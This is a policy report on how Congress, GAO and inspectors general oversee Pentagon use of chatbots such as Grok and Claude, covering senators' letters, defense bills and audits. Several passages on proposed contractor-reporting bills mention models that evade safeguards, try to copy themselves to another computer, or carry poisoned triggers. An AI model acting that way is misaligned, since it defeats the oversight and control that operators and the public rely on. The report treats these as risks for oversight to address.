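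Some test results should be kept secret because an enemy could exploit them, such as a finding that a model often confuses two types of missile launcher. But it is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing how many answers testers had graded, whether 3,000 or none.

Contracts may also contain prices and technical details that companies consider trade secrets, and federal law punishes officials who disclose these without authorization. Agencies can generally share such material with a committee, but they have more reason to be wary of a single senator who wants it published. A company can waive its own commercial secrecy, but not the government's classification. In July, Warren urged seven of the eight companies with classified agreements to release their contracts in full. OpenAI, the eighth, had received its own letter in March.

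### The letters about Grok

The first letter, from Senator Elizabeth Warren, was dated September 10, 2025, two months after xAI received a contract worth up to $200 million and its chatbot Grok praised Hitler. In a release titled *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, Warren's office (2025) complained that Grok gave wrong names, dates and details about historical events and natural disasters. Her office acknowledged that all generative AI makes such mistakes, but argued that Grok was different because X users had posted conspiracy theories when Musk asked them for training material. According to MeriTalk, Warren warned that Grok "could harm DoD's strategic decision-making".

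Warren's questions were less about accuracy than the complaint was. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and whether his cost-cutting team had reviewed it. She also asked what work xAI would do, how the Pentagon would use Grok and who would be accountable for any failures. The release mentions no request for test results.

Hegseth had until September 24 to answer the letter about the Pentagon's deal with Musk-owned xAI. When a reporter asked whether he would, a Pentagon spokesperson replied, "For Congressional correspondence, the department responds directly to the author," according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office mentioned the letter in a March 2026 release but did not mention any answer.

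Six other Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth on February 9, 2026, after he announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's network. In the letter, published by Senator Ossoff's office (2026), they asked whether the department had conducted a "comprehensive review and comparison" of Grok and other generative AI, and whether X or any other outside party would have access to the military's prompts, the chatbot's answers or the logs. They requested answers by March 2. A week before the deadline, news broke that the Pentagon had agreed to use Grok on classified systems.

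Warren followed on March 15 with ten requests, due on March 30. Three were for documents: the classified agreement with xAI, all communications about it with Musk or his representatives, and all communications with xAI's employees. Warren also asked how the Pentagon would prevent Grok from leaking secrets and protect it from data poisoning. In two more requests, Warren sought summaries of the warnings about Grok reportedly given by the National Security Agency, the General Services Administration and the Pentagon's former chief of responsible AI, and an account of what the department had done about them. None of those warnings is public, so the summaries might have been the most valuable part of a reply.

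The last two requests were the most relevant to the chatbot's reliability. Warren asked what would stop Grok from contributing to "erroneous targeting decisions" if the Pentagon connected it to critical operational systems. She also asked whether Grok had gone through test and evaluation "as is typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts". That phrase overstates what is typical, because the Pentagon's independent test office would not normally examine a chatbot. An official could have answered truthfully that the usual process did not apply, without revealing whether anyone had checked Grok's answers.

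There is no public sign that the letters slowed the Pentagon down. It added Grok to GenAI.mil on August 31, five months after Warren's deadline.

### The letters about Anthropic and the eight agreements

The third letter, dated March 23 with a reply due on April 6, was mainly about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Warren (2026) asked what evidence supported the label, what milder measures officials had considered, and how the terms offered to OpenAI differed from those offered to Anthropic. Warren also asked two questions about reliability: whether the Pentagon used AI "at any stage" in selecting targets, and how it checked the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information.

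Warren asked in this letter whether the military would keep using Claude after labeling its maker, Anthropic, a risk, and it did. A March 6 memo gave the military 180 days to remove Anthropic's tools, but Vincent reported that the removal was still unfinished on September 11, after the deadline. The California lawsuit revealed more about the evidence behind the label than the letter did, because the judge, unlike Warren, had the power to demand an explanation.

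The fourth letter, dated July 6, followed the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies for classified networks. Warren wrote that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had provided "no details of the breadth or substance of the contracts" except that they allowed "lawful operational use". Her statement is the clearest evidence of what the letters had achieved by then, but it is direct evidence only about the contracts, and the earlier request she cites is the letter about Anthropic. It does not show whether the Pentagon had privately answered any of the questions about Grok's safeguards.

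Warren repeated the two targeting questions word for word, presumably because the Pentagon had not answered them adequately. She also added two questions about accuracy, asking how the Pentagon chooses a model for a particular task and what internal tests it runs to compare the "accuracy and soundness" of different companies' models. The accuracy questions were the last two of ten numbered questions, most of which concerned contract terms, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Answers were due on July 20.

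The table matches the main questions to the failures they address. The last column describes what was public by early December 2026, whether or not it came from a reply.

| Question | Date of letter | Failure it addresses | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who outside the Pentagon can see prompts, answers and logs? | February 9 | Leaks | No answer |
| How will the Pentagon stop Grok from leaking secrets? | March 15 | Leaks | Grok has approval for sensitive unclassified data, but its safeguards on classified networks are not public |
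| How will it protect Grok from data poisoning? | March 15 | Poisoned data | Press reports that tests found Grok more susceptible than other models |
| How does it check targeting information from AI? | March 23 and July 6 | Targeting errors | Press accounts of changes to the Maven software after the Minab strike, without error rates |
| What test and evaluation has Grok gone through? | March 15 | Inadequate testing | No results |
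| How does it compare the accuracy of different models? | July 6 | False or unsound answers | No results |

Even complete answers might have revealed little about how often the chatbots are wrong, because most of the questions are about safeguards and processes. The Pentagon could reply that it has a rigorous process for comparing models without giving any numbers. It would be harder to evade a request for the number of answers testers graded for each model and task, the number with serious errors, and the error rate they had agreed beforehand to accept. The four letters also don't seem to include a question about how many AI-assisted intelligence reports the military has had to withdraw. That number would help show whether the false report about the Chinese ship was rare.

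### What became public by other means

The Pentagon may have sent a reply that was never published. It says it answers the member who wrote the letter directly, and part of an answer could be classified. Warren also has more reason to publish an embarrassing or evasive reply than a reassuring one.

The Pentagon may have answered the AI letters only in part, as it appears to have done when Warren wrote about another subject. In January 2026 she asked about contracts and loans for companies with ties to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) later said that the department "failed to provide answers to the vast majority of questions", which implies that it answered a few. By August, Warren and other senators had taken the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general. In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, they wrote that they had "repeatedly sought,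 and failed to obtain, an explanation". This is only one side's account, and it does not concern chatbots.

No hearing so far appears to have included a detailed public exchange about how often military chatbots are wrong. Officials can make admissions at public hearings, however, as the Central Command chief did in testimony about the Minab strike.

Warren has had opportunities to question defense officials. At an Armed Services hearing in April, she asked Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, about brain injuries among troops in the Iran war (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026). The false report about the Chinese ship came from special operations forces, but CNN did not reveal the incident until September, so senators may not have known to ask Bradley about it. After another hearing, Warren sent Hegseth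 written questions about Pentagon contracts for companies linked to the Trump family (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Following Armed Services Committee Hearing, Warren Questions Hegseth*, 2026).

The Intercept, a news organization, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained some of the contract language that Warren had wanted. It received more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Under the original July 2025 deals, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would, among other things, "enhance military decision making". The planned uses included intelligence, logistics and automated decisions. A companion article reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to "rarely say no".

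Many of the pages are heavily redacted because the law exempts classified information and trade secrets. The set includes one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies, including the xAI agreement, the first item on Warren's list in March. The lawsuit has produced more documents than the letters, but neither has produced much public evidence on accuracy.

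### Publicity and the public record

Critics can fairly describe such letters as partisan publicity. All the signers of the February 9 letter and of Warren's and Warner's letters are Democrats. The Verge had Warren's first letter before other news outlets. The March 15 letter is dated a Sunday, and Warren's office had emailed it to reporters by Monday, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI's Grok Poses Serious Risks to Military, Warren Tells Hegseth* (2026). The answers were not due for another two weeks.

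Some of the letters' contents also make cooperation less likely. Two of the letters call the Iran war illegal. The July letter includes questions about testing and about whether officials discussed Reflection's contract with Donald Trump Jr. Favoritism is a legitimate subject for oversight, but combining it with questions about chatbots makes it easier for the Pentagon to dismiss the whole letter as an attack. The March 15 request for every relevant email, text message and meeting note within 15 days was unrealistic. A short, bipartisan letter with only the testing questions would probably have had a better chance of getting a useful answer.

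But a senator in the minority has few other tools, and publishing a letter helps create pressure. The letter also creates a dated record of the risks members raised. Warren asked about safeguards against targeting errors two weeks after the Minab strike, and asked in July how the Pentagon compares models' accuracy, two months before the story of the Chinese ship broke. Pentagon officials can't later claim that nobody had raised these problems. The new committee chairs could also reuse the questions in a subpoena in January.

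It is harder to show that letters lead to laws. The best candidate is a bill from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who had signed Warner's letter to the companies. The bill, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have 72 hours to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behavior by a model after finding that the problem was material. At least every 90 days, they would also have to certify that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

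The bill overlaps with Warner's letter, which asked the companies about testing, auditing and performance monitoring. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks emphasized insider threats and adversaries stealing technology, concerns that would probably have led to a bill without any letter. The two senators' different reasons may help the bill pass, since a member worried about Chinese spies can support it without accepting Warren's criticism of Hegseth.

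The bill would still leave Congress without enough information about ordinary errors. Companies would report to the Pentagon, which already knows more than it has told Congress. If a model running on a classified network misreads a ship's cargo, its supplier may have no way to find out. The analysts and reviewers who find such errors are best placed to count them, but the bill's reporting duties apply to contractors.

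## Defense laws, spending bills and required reports

The Pentagon must deliver the reports that statutes require, though it can leave a senator's letter unanswered. The defense law for fiscal year 2026 requires it to assess the AI systems it uses most, but not until January 2028. Proposals for 2027 would have staff report AI failures, including near misses like the one with the Chinese ship, to a central office.

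### How Congress orders a report

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year, so members attach many smaller measures to it. A reporting provision names the official who must report, the subject and the deadline. The report usually goes to the armed services and appropriations committees, not to the public, although Congress can require an unclassified version.

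Committees also give instructions in the reports that accompany their bills. These instructions are not law, and the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that committee report instructions on how an agency should spend its money don't legally bind the agency. Officials usually comply anyway, because the same committees will write next year's bill. Committees can also use the reports to ask the Government Accountability Office for an audit.

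The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could waive a testing rule that appears only in a committee report, but not one in the NDAA.

Congress can also withhold money. Section 1509 of the 2026 law limits funds for a project to link the military's sensors and commanders until the secretary provides a framework for measuring its progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A milder penalty is to restrict officials' travel, which the Senate's bill for 2027 does in several places, according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

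Withholding money gets officials' attention, but it can delay a program that Congress wants. It also works better for getting a report on time than for getting a good one, since a thin report may be enough to release the funds.

### The 2026 defense law

President Trump signed the 2026 NDAA on December 18, 2025, nine days after GenAI.mil opened. The table lists the provisions most relevant to chatbots.

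| Section | What it requires | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Notice to Congress when the Pentagon waives its autonomous weapons directive | Within 30 days of each waiver |
| 1512 | A security policy for all AI systems, covering data poisoning and other attacks | Policy by June 16, 2026; report by August 31, 2026 |
| 1513 | Security standards for AI contractors | Status update by June 16, 2026 |
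| 1533 | A team to set standards for AI models and assess major systems | Team by June 1, 2026; standards by June 1, 2027; assessments by January 1, 2028 |
| 1534 | A task force on isolated environments where staff can try out AI | Task force by April 1, 2026; briefing by August 1, 2026 |
| 1535 | A steering committee on advanced AI | Committee by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027 |

Section 1533 comes closest to addressing false answers. It requires performance standards and testing procedures for models, with the level of assessment depending on the risk of the use. But it sets no acceptable error rate and doesn't define the levels of risk. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) called this understandable because Congress can't easily correct an outdated technical standard.

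The schedule is harder to defend, because by the time the assessments are due, GenAI.mil will have been open for more than two years and the Pentagon will probably have replaced the original models several times. The CDAO promotes the chatbots and also leads the team that will assess them.

The duty to assess also applies only to "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year in the department. GenAI.mil easily qualifies. A specialized chatbot with 400 users at an intelligence headquarters would not, even if commanders around the world acted on the reports it helped write. The threshold is a reasonable way to limit the work of assessment, but it measures danger poorly because, as Basumallik and colleagues noted, the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, might have few users.

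Sections 1512 and 1513 deal with attacks rather than ordinary mistakes. A good security policy could make it harder to plant a false crane capacity in a chatbot's documents, but it wouldn't stop the chatbot from inventing one. Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI down. Hegseth's strategy memo, issued three weeks after the law, favored speed.

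The steering committee considers future systems that might match human abilities across most tasks. It has to meet only once every three months and has no staff or budget of its own. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. Such attention may do more to make the committee useful than anything in the statute.

Section 6603, a separate part of the law, covers the intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, it calls for testing standards for common uses of AI that include "performance, efficacy, safety, fairness", among other qualities. These standards are broader than a security check and would suit a chatbot that summarizes intercepts. However, they may not cover every military intelligence office. They might not apply, for example, to the special operations headquarters where the analyst behind the report on the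 Chinese ship worked.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 2026 deadlines. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it had set up the steering committee due on April 1. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the committee may well exist. The Pentagon also doesn't appear to have published the security policy or the August report on it. Members of the defense committees may know more, because Section 1533 entitles them to a briefing within 30 days of each major milestone.

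Neither the Congressional Research Service nor Basumallik and colleagues mention withheld money or any other penalty for missing the AI deadlines. The Pentagon therefore faces little consequence for a late report on AI unless a committee decides to pursue the matter.

### Incident reporting in the bills for 2027

The House and Senate versions of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, both included a way to collect reports of AI failures. The most detailed wording comes from a House subcommittee's May draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

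Section 1501 of that draft would create a single program for the whole department. Staff would have to report an event in which an AI system

- caused unintended operational, safety or security harm,
- operated outside its approved limits,
- seriously degraded a mission or its own reliability in realistic conditions, or
- could foreseeably have led to significant harm.

The last of these would cover the report on the Chinese ship. Forces called off the boarding, so the false report may have caused no lasting harm, but it plainly could have. A designated official would look for patterns across incident reports and issue warnings. If an incident required a department-wide response, the Pentagon would have to make any fixes before using the system again.

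Minab is a harder case because the definition covers what an AI system "causes". If Maven only repeated a wrong entry from another database, officials could argue that the AI worked as designed and that the database failed. The same disagreement will arise whenever software passes on someone else's mistake.

The draft would protect people who report in good faith from retaliation based on the report alone. This protection is essential because an analyst who has sent false information up the chain of command has a reason to keep quiet, but it can't help if the analyst never notices the error. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the program as the first of its kind and many of its details as vague. For instance, the draft requires "prompt" reporting but doesn't define that in hours or days.

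Congress would receive a yearly report through 2031, in unclassified form, with the number of incidents and the main trends. No such count is public now. It would have to be read carefully, because the number of reports depends on much more than how often AI is wrong:

reports = AI-assisted documents × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of those reported

Suppose staff produce a million documents with AI in a year and 1% contain a serious error. If people notice half of the errors and report a tenth of those they notice, the program will receive

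1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 500 reports

The total will rise to 1,500 if staff then come to trust the program and report three errors in ten, and it will fall if they become complacent and notice fewer errors, even if the chatbots' error rate stays the same. To learn that rate, Congress would also need the number of documents and the results of checks on a random sample, neither of which the draft requires. Its program would still be valuable for finding out how failures happen, because one well-described incident can reveal this.

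### Testing and limits on use

Section 1513 of the House draft would fill a gap in the Pentagon's weapons directive, which generally doesn't cover software that only advises. Within a year, the Pentagon would have to write rules for AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. Its examples are operational planning and target development. The rules would have to include testing and training in proportion to the risk, and a way to trace what a system did. Twice a year through 2032, the Pentagon would tell Congress which systems it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them.

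The word "intended" could exclude general-purpose chatbots, since a planner can ask one about a target even if it was not intended for target development. If the Pentagon classified systems by their official purpose, GenAI.mil could count as office software regardless of how people used it. A rule based on actual use would be harder to enforce but would fit chatbots better.

Section 1512 of the same draft would write into law Hegseth's goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. The CDAO would keep a registry of each model's versions, performance and security status, which could be very useful to testers. But its yearly report to Congress would cover progress towards the 30-day goal. Existing testing requirements would still apply, but the section would not add any standard for accuracy.

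The subcommittee's accompanying instructions have a similar emphasis. The Pentagon is to evaluate Thunderforge, a project that uses AI agents in military planning, by March 1, 2027. The evaluation must cover the project's effect on the "quality and speed" of planning, and whether agents can find strategies that people would miss. The evaluators could choose to count errors as part of quality. The Pentagon is also to produce a case study of GenAI.mil by the same date, but its subject is how easily the platform's data and software can move between companies' clouds.

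The Senate's version is firmer. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, one provision would write the review of autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into law, with standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had added a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force.

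The House would mostly tell the Pentagon which subjects its rules must cover, while the Senate would write more of the rules itself. The Senate's approach gives the Barrier Removal Board less to waive. But Congress might need a new law to fix a mistake, and a rule written for 2026 models could be a poor fit for 2029 models. Basumallik and colleagues suggested an expiry date after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit the rules.

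In either version, a requirement for human judgment would do more good if someone also had to examine the original evidence. A smaller measure in the Senate bill would require a study of how AI affects its users' skills and put a senior official in charge of the issue. This matters for checking evidence because an analyst who rarely reads raw intercepts may eventually be unable to tell when a summary of them is wrong.

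### The negotiated text

On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that combines the bill it approved on June 16 with the one the House passed on July 22. The House also released a version on December 8. The negotiations had not settled everything, according to the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Both chambers still had to pass the same text and send it to the president.

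Testing rules usually go in Title II, which covers research and testing. Four sections of that title in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) are relevant, but only slightly.

Section 212 concerns the deputy directors of the operational test office and the "availability of annual reports". If it requires the reports to be made available, those missing from the office's website could return, though they would rarely cover chatbots.

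Section 217 sets up a directory of test facilities and regional test hubs. It follows a House proposal to list every site in the country where the Pentagon could test weapons and new technology. The Pentagon can test a chatbot in an ordinary office, since it mainly needs realistic questions and people to grade the answers. Section 218 revises an alternative way of testing certain acquisition programs. Those programs probably won't include chatbots that the Pentagon rents as a service.

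Section 234 creates a trial of software that automatically tracks where an AI system's sensitive data is and how well it is protected. The section seems to come from an amendment by Representative Richard McCormick for a three-year Army pilot, listed in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*. Such software might detect that a chatbot can open files its users aren't allowed to see, but it wouldn't detect false statements based on permitted files.

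No heading in Title II mentions the accuracy of language models. The House draft's incident program, decision-support rules and 30-day framework were all in Title XV, on cyberspace, so their absence from Title II doesn't mean that the negotiators dropped them. Of the proposals for 2027, the incident program and the decision-support rules would do the most to address the failures seen so far, while a final law with only the Title II measures would do very little.

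### The Senate spending bill

An NDAA authorizes programs, but a separate spending bill funds them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) came in mid-November, more than six weeks after the fiscal year began. The committee recommended about $1.07 trillion.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes several new reporting requirements meant to get budget details to Congress sooner. Earlier figures could help members see what the Pentagon spends on chatbots, but they wouldn't show how often the chatbots are wrong.

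Appropriators could also, for example, withhold a tenth of GenAI.mil's funding until the CDAO reported error rates for the portal's five most common uses. This would be a stronger demand than any in Warren's letters.

Late spending bills weaken this power. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which continues funding largely on the previous year's terms, so new conditions have to wait for the full bill. According to the committee's statement, the military operated under such a resolution for all of fiscal year 2025, for the first time in its history.

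### Would the Banks–Gillibrand bill have caught the ship report?

Banks and Gillibrand's October 2026 bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would give the defense secretary 180 days to write the reporting rules for large AI contractors. According to Vincent, the companies would have to report security incidents within 72 hours and worrying model behavior within seven days. They would also have to disclose their security measures, who has access to their models' weights (the numbers set during training), and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted.

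The bill would almost certainly not have caught the false report about the Chinese ship, and it might not have applied. Nobody has named the chatbot, and if the government built it, there may have been no contractor with a duty to report. The bill's $100 million threshold could also exclude a smaller supplier.

Even a large supplier would probably not have known about the error, because the analyst was working with secret intelligence. The company could have reported the error to the Pentagon only if the Pentagon had already told the company about it.

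An ordinary hallucination is also not clearly the kind of behavior the bill is meant to address. Its stated purpose is to protect the military from risks "arising from the security practices of such contractors". A model that tries to copy itself to another computer would count, but misreading a cargo list is the kind of error every supplier already warns about. Requiring companies to report each false statement would overwhelm the Pentagon with reports, so there was good reason to leave such errors out.

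A report that arrives within seven days can help prevent the next incident, but it may also come too late to stop forces from acting on false intelligence, which they may do within hours.

The bill would be more useful against the dangers it was written for. A poisoned model can behave normally until it encounters a trigger, and the supplier may be the first to learn that someone tampered with the training data. If the supplier reported this, the Pentagon would know to withdraw the model before anyone used the trigger. The certification companies would make every 90 days is a weaker safeguard. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day goal for new models, it could adopt and replace several versions between certifications.

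### Gillibrand's broader bill

In June, Gillibrand had introduced a more ambitious Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would require tests before use as well as reports afterwards. It was one of several bills that year to limit military AI, including one from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat.

It would apply to "high-consequence" uses, which include combining intelligence or recommending targets for lethal operations. An under secretary or more senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, recorded its known limitations and ways of failing, and trained its operators. The armed services committees would receive a summary of the tests 15 days before the first use of each category of system. In extraordinary circumstances, notice could come up to 48 hours afterwards.

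If it contained numbers, that summary would be the most useful document in these proposals for judging accuracy. The bill requires testing "sufficient to assess" reliability but lets the Pentagon set the sample size and acceptable error rate.

The bill is also more detailed than most about the person in the loop. It would require that the responsible decision-maker have access to the information behind important outputs, where technically feasible, and the practical ability to stop using the system. Under that rule, someone planning to board the Chinese ship should have been able to see which intercept mentioned nuclear parts.

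It is less certain that the rule would have applied. The bill's definitions mention "military decision support in time-sensitive operations" as a possible high-consequence use, but its list of mandatory categories does not include it. A boarding by armed personnel isn't necessarily a lethal operation. The secretary could choose to add such uses to the list.

Contractors would report incidents on the same 72-hour and seven-day schedule as in the later bill, but the secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Members could learn of stolen weights within 10 days of the discovery, and of worrying behavior within about two weeks. The secretary would also have to notify them of incidents that the Pentagon discovered itself. The definition of an incident covers unauthorized changes to a model's standing instructions or filters, the kind of change xAI blamed for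 Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025.

Finally, the bill would ban the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or to launch them. With exceptions, it would also ban the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons and from using AI to track or profile people in the United States. These last two bans resemble the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop. A law would settle who sets such limits more clearly than a contract dispute, since it would bind every supplier's models equally, but it wouldn't make the permitted uses any more accurate.

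Both of Gillibrand's bills will expire when this Congress ends in January unless they become law first, alone or as part of the NDAA. Their sponsors can introduce them again.

### Reports that chatbots write

Almost all of these measures depend on written reports from the Pentagon, which now uses chatbots to help write them. In June 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described loading the relevant papers into an AI tool and having it draft a report to Congress. The work took five hours of staff time instead of 200, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*.

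Another official, Jacob Glassman, had told a similar story earlier in the year. A short-staffed team used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and told Glassman it was "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman didn't name the report, so outsiders can't check the claim.

Congress required about 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures that Rogelberg cites. Many repeat the previous year's structure with new numbers, so it is easy to see the appeal of a chatbot that can do much of that work quickly from the right documents. A timely report with a few small errors may be more useful to Congress than a perfect one delivered a year late.

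But five hours leaves little time for checking. If a report contains 100 factual claims and each takes five minutes to compare with its source, the checking alone would take more than eight hours. If the chatbot gets 98% of the claims right, the unchecked report would contain two false ones on average. Michael may have meant only the time needed for a draft, with review to follow. In that case the saving is smaller than 195 hours, though it could still be large.

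Omissions worry overseers more than invented facts, because a committee's staff can question a strange number but can't notice that a report omits a failed test they have never heard of. If a chatbot condenses 300 pages of test results into ten and leaves out the worst result, the report will look complete, and the official who signs it may not know about the omission either. Making a false statement to Congress is a crime only if done knowingly, so an honest official who trusted the draft would not have committed it.

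The problem is most serious for reports about AI. The steering committee's report is due in January 2027, and the House draft would add yearly reports on AI incidents. Staff could ask GenAI.mil to write either one. Even if the model isn't biased in its own favor, the weakness that causes errors in intelligence reports could also cause errors in the reports meant to count them.

Congress could reduce the risk without banning the use of chatbots to draft reports. It could require the Pentagon to say which parts of a report a chatbot drafted, name the person who checked them, and attach the underlying test data. The data would help most because committee staff could compare the report with its sources themselves, though with some 1,400 reports a year they would have time to do this for only a few.

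## Audits and inspector general investigations

Auditors can see records that the Pentagon withholds from individual members of Congress. GAO works for Congress and is outside the departments it audits. An inspector general works inside a department and reports to its head and to Congress. Both have examined how the Pentagon manages AI and found overdue policies, vacant posts and a council that had stopped meeting. Neither appears to have published an error rate for a military chatbot.

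### What auditors can demand

Federal law requires agencies to give GAO the records it needs, and GAO can sue an agency that refuses, though it very rarely does. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study of how agencies buy AI, GAO reviewed a classified list of more than 200 Pentagon AI activities and analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from four agencies. The contracts and agreements were all older than the ones Warren has asked for.

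GAO takes most of its assignments from laws, committee reports and committee leaders, including those from the minority party. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, and Thom Tillis, a Republican subcommittee chairman, requested the study of AI purchases. Other members usually have to persuade a committee or subcommittee leader to request an audit.

The Pentagon's inspector general has a legal right to the department's records and can subpoena documents and testimony from people outside the government. An investigator could therefore question the analyst who wrote the report on the Chinese ship and the company, if any, that supplied the chatbot.

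These powers are weakest in intelligence and military operations, the areas where the two incidents of 2026 occurred. GAO can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The defense secretary can stop the inspector general from starting or finishing work that requires access to operational plans, intelligence matters and certain other secrets, if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then notify Congress within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to explain. Hegseth could probably use this power to block an inquiry into either the ship report or the Minab strike, but the committees would find out.

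Neither the GAO nor the inspector general can order the Pentagon to change anything. After a GAO report, the department has 180 days to tell Congress what it has done about the recommendations, and it can report that it has done nothing.

### GAO's report on Responsible AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), published on October 14, 2026, is the most detailed public audit so far. It covers Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested the review in 2024, in the report accompanying its defense bill for fiscal year 2025, and GAO worked on it for two years.

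CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. They thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. One "use" can be as large as Maven, so the count is a poor guide to how many people rely on AI or what they do with it. Still, the Pentagon doesn't have to publish an inventory, and this is one of the few totals available.

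The CDAO writes the guidance for Responsible AI, and the services and agencies carry it out. They are supposed to work out shared problems in the Responsible AI Working Council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work, and Air Force officials struggled to learn what other parts of the department were doing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council still has no charter that defines its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

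The council had resumed by the time GenAI.mil opened, so the earlier pause doesn't directly explain the errors of 2026. But the services were setting up their own oversight during that pause, and CNN later reported that military organizations had no common standard for verifying AI-generated information.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but in February 2026 only three were filled. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, Matthew Johnson, left that February, and it is unclear whether he was one of the three.

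Three people can write guidance for 378 uses of AI, but they can't check many of them. Just grading the 3,000 answers needed to test one chatbot on one task would take them about four months. The services are supposed to do most of the testing themselves, so the staff shortage matters less if the services have capable testers.

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI listed 64 tasks. Nearly four years later, in April 2026, 29 of them (45%) were unfinished, though this count doesn't show which tasks mattered most.

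### The survey of ten components

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. The ten were the five military services, two intelligence agencies, the agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and the special operations and cyber commands. The uses included AI agents and target-recognition software.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |
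| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three didn't know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

The components had made more progress on creating oversight bodies than on deciding what those bodies would do. The answers on monitoring are the most relevant to unreliable chatbots, because an update could make a system less accurate without anyone noticing if nobody checks its outputs after deployment. But even a component that promised monitoring might track only whether the system was running and who had logged in.

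GAO cautioned that the results don't represent the whole department. Even if it had drawn the ten uses at random from the 378, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%. The components were also describing their own work, so they may have made it sound better than it was.

The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, and ended almost four months before GenAI.mil opened. GAO updated its summaries of the ten uses through March 2026, but the survey answers date from when far fewer personnel had access to a chatbot. Oversight may have improved since then, or it may have failed to keep up with the number of new users.

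The Marine Corps and the Air Force reported problems that more staff at the CDAO would not solve. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where errors in intelligence and planning can do the most harm. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. An outside tester can still measure how often such a model is wrong, but will find it harder to work out why.

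The meaning of Responsible AI has also changed. The 2022 plan associated the term with trust and accuracy. GAO noted that under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy it also means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. That requirement does not make answers more accurate; it concerns who sets a model's limits, which is the subject of the dispute with Anthropic.

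### Recommendations and what became of earlier ones

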